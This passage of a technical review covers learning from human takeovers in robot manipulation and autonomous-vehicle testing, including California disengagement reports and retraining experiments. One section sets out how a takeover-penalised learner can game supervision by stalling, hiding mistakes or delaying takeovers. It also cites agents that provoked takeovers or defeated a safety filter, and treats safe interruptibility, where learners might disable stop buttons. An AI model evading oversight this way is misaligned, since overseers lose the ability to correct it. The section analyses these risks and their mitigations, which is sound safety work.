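Peng and colleagues tested PVP with people in four simulated environments. In the MetaDrive driving simulator, PVP's policy reached its destination in 86 percent of test drives after 40,000 training steps, of which the person controlled 14,600. Intervention Weighted Regression reached 47 percent and HG-DAgger 5 percent, although the person controlled more than twice as many steps with each. An ordinary reinforcement-learning method needed a million steps to reach 70 percent and crashed about 1,700 times in training, compared with 77 for PVP. Without the loss that spreads values,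 PVP's success rate fell to 22 percent.

PVP did not outperform the people, who succeeded in 97 percent of their own drives. It also did only about as well as HG-DAgger in the later driving comparison by Cai and colleagues, so its large lead over that method does not hold everywhere. Peng and colleagues assume that the person always demonstrates good actions, and they report that poor demonstrations damage learning.

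### HIL-SERL: takeovers as data and success as the reward

If the system can recognise success, it doesn't need to infer a reward from takeovers. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier for each task that gives a reward of 1 when camera images show that the task is complete. Collecting about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of other states took around five minutes. Their system, HIL-SERL, then starts from 20 to 30 demonstrations and lets the robot practise while a person watches and takes over when necessary.

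The system puts the person's actions into both of its data stores, one for demonstrations and one for the robot's own experience. The learner's actions go only into the second. Each training batch draws half its samples from each store, which gives corrections extra weight, as in Intervention Weighted Regression. But the learner does not have to copy the corrections, because discounting gives a higher value to any faster way of succeeding that the robot finds.

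The baseline was HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a comparable number of takeovers. Success rates for six of the tasks, from 100 trials each, were:

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB connector | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
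| Pass an object between two arms | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

HIL-SERL also reached 100 percent on every other task. A method that succeeds in 100 out of 100 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent, but that uncertainty is much smaller than the difference between the methods. HIL-SERL took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for the imitation baselines. A person supervises throughout training, so the training time is a rough measure of human effort, although it includes pauses for computation and resets.

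In this comparison, HIL-SERL had a success signal that HG-DAgger lacked, so the result shows the combined benefit of the signal and reinforcement learning. A separate test measured the effect of the corrections by training the robot with 200 demonstrations but no takeovers. The robot then succeeded in 48 percent of trials with the memory card and none with the dashboard. It flipped an object in a pan every time, so takeovers were not necessary for every task.

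Luo and colleagues warn against long takeovers that complete the task, especially early in training, because they make the learner's value estimates too high. The learner probably overestimates the value of a bad position when a person has repeatedly rescued the robot from it.

### RECAP: corrections for a large pretrained policy

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, applied a related idea to a vision-language-action model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, call the method RECAP. People label each attempt as a success or a failure. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt costs a large extra amount at the end. A second network learns from this data to predict the value $V$ of each observation, which for a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action measures how the prediction changes:

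$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the network predicts that a robot will finish folding a shirt in 1,000 steps. After 50 steps in which the robot drops a sleeve, the network predicts that it will need another 1,100. The advantage is $-50 - 1{,}100 + 1{,}000 = -150$, so the system marks the action as negative in a text input to the policy. If a person then takes over, the system marks all of their actions as positive, whatever the computed advantage. The policy trains on all of the data, good and bad, and at test time it receives the positive mark to prompt the kind of action that training associated with progress.

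Amin and colleagues still assume that people correct well, but they use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would not find alone. They write that taking over is disruptive, that even skilled operators are inconsistent, and that corrections cannot improve subtle qualities such as speed.

The tests covered folding laundry, making espresso with a commercial machine and assembling cardboard boxes, with time limits of 200 to 600 seconds. RECAP had its largest effect on espresso and on the most varied laundry task, where it more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The trained robots also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. One baseline was a version of the model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, so the gains over it reflect the robot's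 own practice and the success labels as well as the corrections. RECAP required much more human effort than HIL-SERL because its pretraining used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) shapes the value estimates around the person's actions during training and compares this approach with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on five physical tasks. Other methods adapt reinforcement learning with takeovers to vision-language-action models. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticizes these methods for making the robot learn the whole task by reinforcement learning instead of dividing it into stages.

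### The incentive to avoid takeovers

RLIF gives its highest possible reward, 0, to any policy that never triggers a takeover. A car that parks at the roadside therefore scores as well as one that drives perfectly, unless the driver also takes over when the car makes no progress. A policy can also improve its score by hiding a mistake from the person's view or making it too gradual to notice. Delaying an unavoidable takeover raises the score too, because discounting shrinks later penalties.

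This can happen without the policy trying to escape supervision, because training reinforces whatever reduces takeovers, whether the policy is doing the task well or only looks acceptable to the person. The proof for RLIF excludes the problem by assuming that takeovers depend only on how good the learner's action is. That assumption fails if the person is tired or their camera shows only part of the scene.

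The robot tests are some evidence against the problem in short tasks. Luo and colleagues measured whether the peg was in the hole as well as how often people intervened, and the robot had learned the task. Tests lasting hours, with one person watching several robots, would be more informative because the person would miss more mistakes.

Peng and colleagues showed that the opposite incentive is also real, since their learner provoked takeovers when takeovers were rewarded. In a 2018 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, an agent under a learned filter for dangerous actions found inputs that defeated the filter. Neither experiment used RLIF, but in both the learner exploited the supervision mechanism instead of doing what the designers intended.

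Task success should be measured separately from takeovers, because if takeovers become rarer but success without supervision doesn't improve, the policy may only be learning to avoid takeovers. Adding a reward for finishing the task also helps. With 10 points for success and −1 for a takeover, a robot that finishes after one takeover earns 9, while one that stalls without a takeover earns 0, ignoring discounts. However, this added reward requires a success signal, which RLIF was designed to do without.

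### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied a learner that a person sometimes interrupts and whose designers do not want the interruptions to affect what it learns. They were concerned that a learner expecting reward might come to avoid interruptions, for example by disabling the stop button. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2016), in *New paper safely interruptible agents*, described the work as a new approach to corrigibility, which means that an AI system does not resist correction by its operators.

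Their definition concerns where learning ends up. As a programmer's notebook titled *Outdated* points out, interruptions may still influence a safely interruptible learner along the way, provided that it converges to the behavior of an optimal learner that nobody interrupts. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning already satisfies the definition and that another common rule, Sarsa, does so after a simple change. The difference is in how each one values the next state:

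$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'_{\text{taken}}).$$

Suppose a delivery robot can earn 10 by using a short corridor or 6 by taking a longer route. Half the time, a person stops it in the corridor and sends it back, and it earns nothing. Without discounting, Sarsa learns from the actions that followed, including the person's, so it values the corridor at 5 and the robot starts to avoid it. Q-learning uses the best action available in the corridor, which is to continue, so it keeps the value at 10. Sarsa can be changed to use the action the robot's own policy would have chosen instead of the one the person imposed. With either Q-learning or the modified Sarsa, the robot must sometimes get through uninterrupted to learn what the corridor is worth.

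This protection fails if interruption changes the reward $r$. Much like the modified Sarsa, RLIF updates with the learner's own next action, but its reward depends on interruption. The corridor is then worth about −0.5 and the longer route 0, so the robot avoids the corridor under any of these rules. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes the same risk that agents will avoid states they associate with interruption, and adds that agents learning together may also learn from one another's interruptions.

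Whether avoiding the corridor is a fault depends on why the person intervened. The designers want the robot to learn from the takeover if it was about to hit someone, but not if the floor was being cleaned. Safe interruptibility treats every interruption as irrelevant to how good the robot's behavior was, while RLIF treats every one as evidence of a mistake. If the person could mark the reason for each takeover, the system could apply the right rule.

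HIL-SERL comes closer to the safe rule while still learning from people. Its reward depends on task success, and its update uses the action the learner's policy would choose next. A takeover therefore adds examples of useful actions without rewarding or penalizing the interruption itself. However, the proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa do not carry over to neural networks, and the inflated values after long takeovers show that a rescue can still distort what the robot learns.

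RECAP's value network learns from how each attempt ended, including any part that a person controlled. If a rescued attempt counts as a success, the network may estimate that the state just after a mistake is 300 steps from completion, even though the robot would have failed alone, and so underestimate how bad the mistake was. This gives the robot no reason to avoid takeovers, but it may teach the robot to tolerate errors that a person has always fixed.

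## Road-test records of autonomous-vehicle disengagements

The takeover experiments on robots used a few supervisors and tasks that mostly lasted minutes, while companies testing autonomous vehicles on California's roads have supervised their cars over millions of miles. From 2014 until 2026, state rules required these companies to report when a test driver, or the car itself, switched the automated mode off because of a failure or a safety concern. These reports are the best-known public record of disengagements, and newspapers, campaigners and researchers have used them to judge whether the cars are improving.

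### What companies had to report

Until 2026, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations covered cases where a failure of the technology was detected or where safe operation required the test driver to take control immediately. For a car with no driver, a deactivation counted if the safety of the vehicle, its occupants or the public required it, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). In the terms of the robot experiments, a disengagement is learner-gated if the car starts it and human-gated if the driver does.

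Each company sent an annual file to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The 2023 fields listed in Ward's *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) include the date, the vehicle, the type of road, whether a driver was present, who started the disengagement (the car, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger) and a short description of the cause. The files also give each vehicle's monthly automated miles (*Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, 2021).

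In one entry that Ward reproduces, a safety driver took over after judging the car too close to the lane boundary. The company gave the cause as "object, lane detection or other issue" and added that the roads were dry. The entry omits the car's speed, its distance from the line, what the car was about to do and how the driver steered.

### The latest figures and the end of the requirement

Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on California's public roads from December 2024 to November 2025, the latest published year, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The Assembly's paper puts the driverless part at 4.192 million miles. The year before, companies drove 4,498,066 test miles, of which 552,895 were driverless, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged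 by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Driverless testing therefore grew more than sevenfold in a year, while testing with a driver grew by about a fifth.

These totals leave out simulation, private roads, other states and all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs for commercial service. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. All companies' test miles for roughly that period totaled about 23 million, so most of Waymo's driving must have fallen outside the disengagement rule.

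The California DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that no longer require disengagement reports. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that disengagements often happen for discretionary or routine reasons, particularly when a driver is on board, and do not necessarily indicate a failure. The companies that made this argument had an interest in reporting less, but researchers had raised similar doubts for years.

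The new rules replace the annual file with more specific reports:

- takeovers by a test driver in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving
- immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it
- hard braking during testing, on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour
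- miles travelled

Reporting of system failures starts 120 days after the rules take effect. *USA - Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, by the testing company TÜV Rheinland, gives the effective date as 28 April, so reporting starts on 26 August 2026.

The new definition probably excludes many of the takeovers that most resemble a correction in HG-DAgger. For example, a driver might steer away because the car edges too close to a cyclist, even though every component works as designed. The old rule counted this takeover because safe operation required it, but the new one counts it only if the company classes the car's behavior as a system failure.

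### What researchers found in the reports

Ward combined the 2023 files, which contained 6,584 reports from about 20 manufacturers. The reports had only 312 distinct descriptions, so each one covered 21 disengagements on average. Ward applied topic modelling, which represents a text as a mixture of recurring groups of words, and then used a clustering algorithm to sort the 312 descriptions into eight clusters. Ward named the clusters by hand and counted the original reports in each.

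Ward describes 3,566 of the year's disengagement reports, or 54 percent, as cases where the car's decisions departed from expected safe behavior. In 1,926 of these, or 29 percent of all the year's disengagements, the reported cause was a wrong prediction that led to an unsatisfactory motion plan. This suggests that planning around mistaken predictions is a larger problem than broken hardware.

But the counts depend on how companies write their reports. Ward found that each company generally had its own templates. The words "velocity", "pedal" and "pressed" each occur 76 times in one of the eight groups and 25 times in another. This suggests that the algorithm grouped some descriptions by a company's stock phrase as well as by the kind of failure. A single company with many disengagements and one stock phrase could also account for most of the largest category.

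*Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) explains that the DMV set no standard list of causes for disengagements, so earlier researchers made their own. Some put disengagements that companies had planned as part of fault-injection tests in a separate category. The share of disengagements due to each cause is therefore hard to compare between studies.

Ward also reviews seven earlier analyses. Sinha and colleagues, using reports up to 2019, found that disengagements started by the car became rarer as companies accumulated miles, but that drivers kept starting them at a high rate. According to Ward, *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline* (Zhang, Yang and Zhou, 2021) found that test drivers started 80 percent of the disengagements in reports from 2014 to 2020, either because a manoeuvre made them uncomfortable or as a precaution.

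Ward takes the high rate of driver takeovers as a sign that people still don't trust the technology. The confident errors of learner-gated robots suggest another explanation. A car can hand over control only when it detects a problem, so as its developers fix the problems it can detect, a larger share of the remaining ones will be mistakes that only a person notices. Both explanations predict that drivers start most disengagements, so telling them apart would require checking what would have happened without each takeover.

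Some statistical findings are also weaker than they sound. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* cites studies in which cumulative disengagements rose with cumulative mileage. Neither total can fall, so both would rise whether the cars were getting better or worse. It also cites a 2016 study by Dixit, Chand and Nair as evidence about drivers' trust. That study found a high correlation between the monthly numbers of automatic and manual disengagements, but more driving in a month would raise both numbers even if trust did not change.

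Anderberg and Olsson tried to turn disengagement reports up to 2022 into virtual test scenarios. Ward writes that they found the data very repetitive and often too sparse to reconstruct what happened.

### Why a lower rate may not mean a better car

Reported rates can be very low. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* reports that Waymo and Cruise each had about 0.1 disengagements per 1,000 miles between December 2017 and November 2019. The trade press has ranked companies by this measure, for example in *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif.* (Matthews, 2019). However, the DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

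A company's disengagement rate can change just because it tests on different roads. Boggs, Arvin and Khattak, whose study Ward summarises, found that cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways. Suppose a company's software has 0.2 disengagements per 1,000 miles on streets and 1 on freeways for two years in a row. If the company moves most of its testing from freeways to streets in the second year, its overall rate falls even though its rate on each type of road stays the same.

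| Road | Miles, year 1 | Disengagements, year 1 | Miles, year 2 | Disengagements, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | 100,000 | 20 | 175,000 | 35 |
| Freeways | 100,000 | 100 | 25,000 | 25 |
| Total | 200,000 | 120 | 200,000 | 60 |

The overall rate halves, from 0.6 to 0.3 per 1,000 miles, with the same software. Even if the software had caused 50 percent more disengagements per mile on both kinds of road, the overall rate would still have fallen to 0.45. Separate rates for streets and freeways would reveal this, but the public files break mileage down by vehicle and month, not by type of road.

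Companies can also interpret the rule differently. The old rule's text covers detected failures and takeovers needed for safe operation. The California DMV's 2026 statement describes it as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. If 70 of a company's 100 takeovers were precautionary, it might report either 30 or 100 disengagements, depending on which reading it followed. Companies have a reason to prefer the narrower reading when a low count helps them. Under the new rules, the DMV requires a company applying for driverless testing to report its system failures from the past year.

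The driver also affects the rate. Suppose a car makes its driver uneasy 20 times in 10,000 miles, and only two of those situations would have ended in a collision. A driver who takes over every time produces a rate of 2 per 1,000 miles. A more relaxed driver who takes over only five times, including both dangerous situations, produces a rate of 0.5. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the rate may fall as drivers come to trust a vehicle, even if the system has not changed. The rate may also fall if the company changes the threshold at which the car hands over control.

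The cautious driver supplies four times as many corrections for training, but many of them are for driving that was acceptable. If drivers come to trust the car too much, it loses corrections that it needs. Changes in trust also break the timing assumption that Expert Intervention Learning relies on.

If a car brakes late with nobody at the wheel, it continues, stops or crashes, and no takeover by a nervous driver is recorded. Adding driverless miles to the total therefore lowers the disengagement rate even if the driving does not improve. The replacement measures have a related weakness. Hard braking counts only in automated mode, so the event is left out of the data if a driver takes over before the car brakes.

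The records also cannot show what the car would have done without the takeover. Favarò and colleagues, in another study that Ward reviews, found one accident for every 178 disengagements in reports up to January 2017. This could mean that nearly all takeovers were unnecessary, or that drivers prevented many crashes. A company can replay a recorded scene in a simulator to estimate what would have happened, but the result depends on how the simulator moves the other road users.

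Chance is a further problem for companies that drive fewer miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the lowest rate in 2019 as 76 disengagements per million miles. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) gives 50,000 miles as the minimum for each phase of testing a light vehicle. At the 2019 rate, a company would expect about four disengagements over that distance, but about one time in four it would see two or fewer with no change in the car.

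Disengagement counts alone do not establish how often the technology failed, because the legal definition covered takeovers that a driver considered necessary for safety as well as failures of the technology. *Autonomous Vehicles Not Ready for Deployment Without Drivers to Grab the Wheel*, by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, presents Waymo's 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles as 124 failures of the technology.

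### The logs inside companies

Even an accurate public disengagement report could not be used to train a policy, because a sentence about a lane boundary does not include what the car observed at each step or how the driver steered after taking over. The vehicle's own log could include both, along with data from the seconds before the takeover.

The state's rules partly show what companies record. The old rule required a company to retain data about disengagements as soon as it received a testing permit. According to the Assembly's paper, when police issue a notice that an autonomous vehicle broke a traffic law, the DMV may request video and data on the vehicle's speed, acceleration, braking, steering and distance from objects in its path. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes that the DMV's data do not reveal the underlying cause of a failure, but that logs from a testing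 programme could.

The DMV had proposed that companies describe every factor that contributed to each hard-braking event, but it dropped the idea because they would have had to collect and review the information by hand. Takeover logs need similar review before anyone trains on them, because some takeovers are routine switches to manual driving, not corrections.

According to the Assembly's paper, a Pony.ai test car hit a street sign in October 2021, within 2.5 seconds of a diagnostic check turning off its driving system. The check could mistake a tiny rounding difference for an error in the car's location. Pony.ai corrected the code. Training the policy to steer differently would not have removed the fault, because the fault was in the check.

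The same paper describes two other repairs, both prompted by public failures. Cruise recalled its software after complaints about hard braking, and Waymo updated its cars after a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 left them stopped at dark traffic signals. The paper does not report whether either company trained a model on its logs or used takeovers to do so.

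## Experiments that retrain driving policies on takeovers

Since 2025, several research groups, most of them including members from Chinese vehicle companies, have compared driving policies before and after retraining on takeovers, a comparison that can't be made from disengagement counts alone. Safety drivers took over in ordinary traffic in some experiments, while a program took over in a simulator in others.

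### Open-loop training and closed-loop driving

Most of these policies start with open-loop training. The model receives recorded observations and predicts the path that the recorded driver followed over the next few seconds, and training reduces the distance between the predicted and recorded paths. The next observation comes from the recording, whatever the model predicts. In closed-loop driving, the model's output moves the car and so changes the next observation. In the theory of behavior cloning, this is the difference between the states the expert visits and the states the learner visits. A second stage of training, usually called *post-training*, aims at closed-loop behavior instead of offline fit, according to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

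Open-loop error is a poor guide to closed-loop driving. Bench2Drive, a test of 220 difficult routes in the CARLA driving simulator, gives each policy a driving score that combines how much of the route it completes with how many rules it breaks. *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) lists open-loop error and driving score for several models. UniAD had an average open-loop error of 0.73 metres and a driving score of 46. DriveAdapter had a larger error, 1.01 metres, and scored 64, although it also received more precise navigation input.

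Closed-loop training takes more compute because each action requires a new set of simulated camera images. *OPTED* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning is especially compute-intensive because it needs very many of these steps, whereas DAgger-style training needs far fewer.

### TakeAD: a program takes over in a simulator

TakeAD begins with a policy that uses images from six cameras to choose one of 4,096 possible paths and to output direct throttle, brake and steering commands. The expert is PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads the exact positions of all road users from the simulator.

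1. The policy drives routes of the types on which it scores badly, while the expert computes its own actions in the background. The expert takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs from the policy's by more than 0.2.
2. The policy trains by imitation on the original demonstrations and all takeovers so far, as in DAgger.
3. The policy trains on the latest takeovers again, this time by preference optimization.

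The five rounds collected between about 5,800 and 8,600 takeover samples each.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from language-model training, where people compare two answers to the same question. It makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate model of the reward. Standard DPO measures the change against a frozen copy of the original model. Liu and colleagues use a variant, SimPO, that does without the copy. Write $y_w$ for the expert's action, $y_l$ for the action the policy rates most probable, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss in state $x$ is

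$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w|x) - \beta\log\pi(y_l|x) - \gamma\big) + \log\sigma(-\gamma),$$

with $\beta = \gamma = 0.1$. Suppose the policy gives going straight a probability of 0.6 and the expert's left turn 0.1. The loss is about 0.098, and training reduces it by raising the second probability relative to the first. Once the left turn is the most probable action, $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the same and the loss is zero.

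The driving score on Bench2Drive rose from 61.8 to 71.4, and the share of routes completed on time without a violation rose from 25 to 41 percent. The open-loop error also rose slightly, from 0.87 to 0.91 metres, so a test on recordings would not have shown the improvement. The scores stopped rising after the fourth round. Liu and colleagues attribute this to limits of the base model, which detects traffic lights but does not recognise their colour.

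They also compared the two kinds of training, apparently after a single round:

| Training on takeovers | Driving score | Routes without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8 | 25% |
| Imitation only | 63.6 | 30% |
| Preference optimization only | 63.4 | 33% |
| Both | 65.9 | 35% |

Adding preference optimization to imitation gained five percentage points, or 11 of the 220 routes. This is modest evidence that the preference step helps. A simple rule that makes a stationary car creep forward had raised the starting policy's driving score by 5.5 points, more than the first round of takeover training.

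No person drove in this experiment; one program supplied the takeovers and another supplied the original demonstrations. PDM-Lite reacts by a fixed rule, perceives everything and never takes over out of nervousness, so TakeAD shows what this training can do with nearly ideal takeovers. Liu and colleagues used a simulated expert because no open dataset of real takeovers was available. *CoReVLA* (2025) uses takeovers by people in an immersive driving simulator, which are somewhat closer to real data.

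### DRARL: finding the reason for a real disengagement

*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,843 disengagements of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou to reconstruct two kinds of dangerous scene in CARLA, with 100 cases of each. In one, a pedestrian or cyclist rushes across the road, and in the other, an overtaking vehicle cuts in sharply. The takeover only marks where to start looking for a cause, and the training does not copy the safety driver's actions.

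The search assumes that a policy fails when another road user does something unfamiliar. A prediction model learns how other road users moved during the policy's original training. For each road user in a disengagement log, it generates 1,000 possible positions one second ahead. A movement counts as unfamiliar if the recorded position has a probability below 0.01 percent under the distribution of these samples. The method searches backward from the takeover and treats the first unfamiliar movement it finds as the start of the reason for the takeover. If it finds none, it classifies the disengagement as casual and discards it.

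The next step is to build an imagined environment around the reason for the takeover. For example, a pedestrian who was expected to yield may have sped up instead. In some training episodes, the simulated pedestrian repeats the recorded rush and only then starts reacting to the car. In others, a behavior model controls the pedestrian from the moment the rush would have begun, and the pedestrian probably yields. The policy trains on these episodes by reinforcement learning, with rewards for speed and progress and a penalty for collisions. Training on both kinds of episodes should teach it to handle the rush without stopping for every pedestrian.

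Training used fewer than 5 percent of the cases of each type. The tests covered all the cases and milder ones, in which the pedestrian only speeds up slightly or the other car only shifts within its lane.

| Training | Crossing: passed | Crossing: collided | Cut-in: passed | Cut-in: collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the logs unchanged | 55% | 45% | 58% | 42% |
| Imagined environment, random starting point | 49% | 12% | 50% | 35% |
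| DRARL | 82% | 0% | 81% | 6% |

In the remaining cases, the car got stuck. This happened to DRARL's policy in 18 percent of the crossing cases and 13 percent of the cut-in cases, so it was still somewhat too cautious. The baseline with a random starting point got stuck in 39 and 15 percent, respectively. Zhou and colleagues also tried starting the imagined environment at the moment of takeover, but the policy hardly improved because the dangerous behavior had already happened by then, which left little to learn from.

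The evidence that DRARL can recognise casual takeovers is weaker. Zhou and colleagues drew 2,400 moments from normal driving and treated each as a casual disengagement. The method found no reason for a takeover in 92.5 percent of them, or 99.7 percent when it considered only road users within 20 metres. But these were not real takeovers, and a nervous driver is more likely to take over when somebody nearby does something unusual.

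DRARL's definition of a takeover reason also leaves out mistakes in familiar surroundings. If a policy drives too close to a kerb while everyone else behaves normally, DRARL finds no unfamiliar movement and discards the takeover as casual. Learner-gated robots similarly miss errors they make with confidence.

### DTCCL: takeovers on autonomous buses

In *DTCCL* (Disengagement-Triggered Contrastive Continual Learning), Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used takeovers by safety drivers on real bus routes. Continual learning means updating a model repeatedly while preserving what it could already do. Buses on fixed routes tend to fail repeatedly at the same places, such as busy merging points, so a correction there may be useful many times.

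The system logs a disengagement when 30 consecutive frames of automated driving are followed by 20 of manual driving. Yang and colleagues replayed the logged scenes in a simulator and kept 756 in which the existing policy consistently failed. This removes casual takeovers more directly than DRARL's method does, but it depends on how closely the simulator reproduces the original traffic.

For each remaining case, the system changes the seconds before the takeover. To make a positive example, it shifts the bus slightly while keeping it safe, or removes vehicles that have no influence on its decision. For a negative example, it might insert a slow vehicle directly ahead or push the bus towards a collision. Contrastive learning then trains the policy's internal representation to place the original scene close to the positive example and far from the negative one. If $z$, $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the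 three representations, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(z,z^+)/\tau}+e^{\text{sim}(z,z^-)/\tau}},$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures how similar two representations are and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences. With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss is 0.69 when both similarities are 0.9, and 0.13 when the similarity to the negative example falls to 0.7.

This loss trains the policy to distinguish scenes that differ in safety, but not how to act in them, so a second loss trains it to copy the driver's correction in the original and positive examples. A third term limits how far the new policy moves from the old one.

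Yang and colleagues compared four policies in their own closed-loop simulator, on more than 2,500 scenes from past disengagements. The overall score, which combines safety, comfort and efficiency, was:

| Policy | Overall score | Avoiding collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 44.6 | 94.6 | 41.1 |
| Imitating the takeovers | 51.5 | 94.5 | 44.5 |
| Imitation with positive examples added | 51.2 | 94.1 | 37.7 |
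| DTCCL | 69.7 | 96.5 | 75.4 |

Adding varied examples to imitation did not help, so the improvement seems to come from the contrastive loss or the limit on change. Most of the improvement was in progress along the route and distance from other traffic, because the original policy already avoided nearly all collisions in the simulator. Yang and colleagues claim an improvement of 48.6 percent, but their scores work out to 56 percent over the original policy and 35 percent over plain imitation. They do not state whether the test scenes exclude the 756 used for training. If the two sets overlap, the comparison overstates how well the policy handles new situations.

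DTCCL shows that real takeovers can supply useful training data. Its reported scores come only from simulation, so they do not show whether the buses needed fewer takeovers afterwards.

### Late corrections and untried alternatives

Late takeovers are a particular problem for a driving model that plans several seconds ahead, because its training targets also include the moments before the takeover. In the example of the drifting car, the path recorded from one second before the takeover contains another second of drift and then the correction.

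Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving While Deployed*, tested a remedy on 11,162 takeover recordings from production vehicles in three Chinese cities, where drivers or safety testers had taken over. They move the human correction earlier. If $p(s)$ is the car's recorded position $s$ seconds from now, the shifted path is

$$\tilde p(s) = p(s+\Delta) - p(\Delta),$$

with $\Delta$ between 0.5 and 2.5 seconds. With $\Delta = 1$, the drifting car in the example starts to correct at once.

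A shifted correction is not always safe, because a turn that was right at the junction may lead over the kerb if the car makes it two seconds earlier. The system therefore adds the model's own 32 plans and three random variations of each to the possible training targets. A second network scores all of them. It learns to give higher scores to paths close to those in ordinary driving and after takeovers, and lower scores to the recorded path in the six seconds before a takeover. The system replaces the recorded path only within those six seconds, and only if another path scores clearly higher, which happened for about a third of the targets there.

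The test used scenes reconstructed from other takeover recordings, with simulated cameras and laser sensors that followed the car's new position. From the success rates that Ren and colleagues report, the numbers of scenes passed were:

| Situation | Scenes | Before retraining | Copying recorded paths | Corrected targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
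| Passing an obstacle against oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 | 442 | 479 |

Even plain copying helped overall, which is good evidence that real takeovers contain useful information despite their flaws. Correcting the targets more than doubled the gain. However, other vehicles in the simulator followed recorded paths and did not react to the car, so braking early may look safer or more dangerous than it would be in traffic.

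The policy passed 71 percent of the scenes before any retraining, although a person had taken over in each. Many of these takeovers may have been unnecessary. But the automated checks mainly tested for collisions, so a car that missed its turn without hitting anything could pass. Navigation problems such as missed turns caused about 36 percent of the takeovers in the raw logs.

Like the public records, takeover logs do not show what would have happened without the takeover. TakeAD still treats the expert's action as better than the policy's at every step of the takeover, including steps where both may have been safe. Ren and colleagues compared their scoring method with one that trains on such pairs of better and worse actions. Policies trained on pairs passed 451 of 591 scenes, while policies trained with the scoring method passed 481. They consider pairs less reliable for long paths because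 the car never fully executes the model's plan.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) address late takeovers by teaching the model to write warnings. Their system, TakeVLA, extends TakeAD with a model that writes a short text before choosing a path. No expert action exists for the second before each takeover, so for that period they train the model only on a warning, such as an instruction to stop now to avoid a collision. With the warnings added, the average time to collision with vehicles ahead rose from 7.5 to 8.0 seconds, while the driving score barely changed. The experts were again programs in CARLA.

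### Forgetting after retraining

Giving takeovers extra weight in retraining, as some robot methods do, may make a policy forget how to drive in ordinary conditions. *Continuous improvement of self-driving cars using dynamic confidence-aware reinforcement learning* calls it a safety concern that more training data does not always improve a driving policy.

TakeVLA's original training set had about 3.1 million frames, and each round added about 50,000 samples from takeovers and the seconds before them. Gao and colleagues varied the share of these new samples in training from 10 to 100 percent. Driving was best at 20 percent, which gives each new sample about 15 times the weight of an original one. Performance declined steadily above that share and was worst at 100 percent. Intervention Weighted Regression, the robot method that draws half of each batch from takeovers, uses a larger share than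 the best one found here.

This experiment is fairly direct evidence that the original data protects the policy, but it does not measure ordinary driving separately, because all Bench2Drive routes contain difficult situations. The scores reported for TakeAD, DTCCL and the policy retrained by Ren and colleagues also do not measure ordinary driving separately. DTCCL's procedure includes a check on normal scenes before each new policy goes to the buses, but Yang and colleagues report no results from it.

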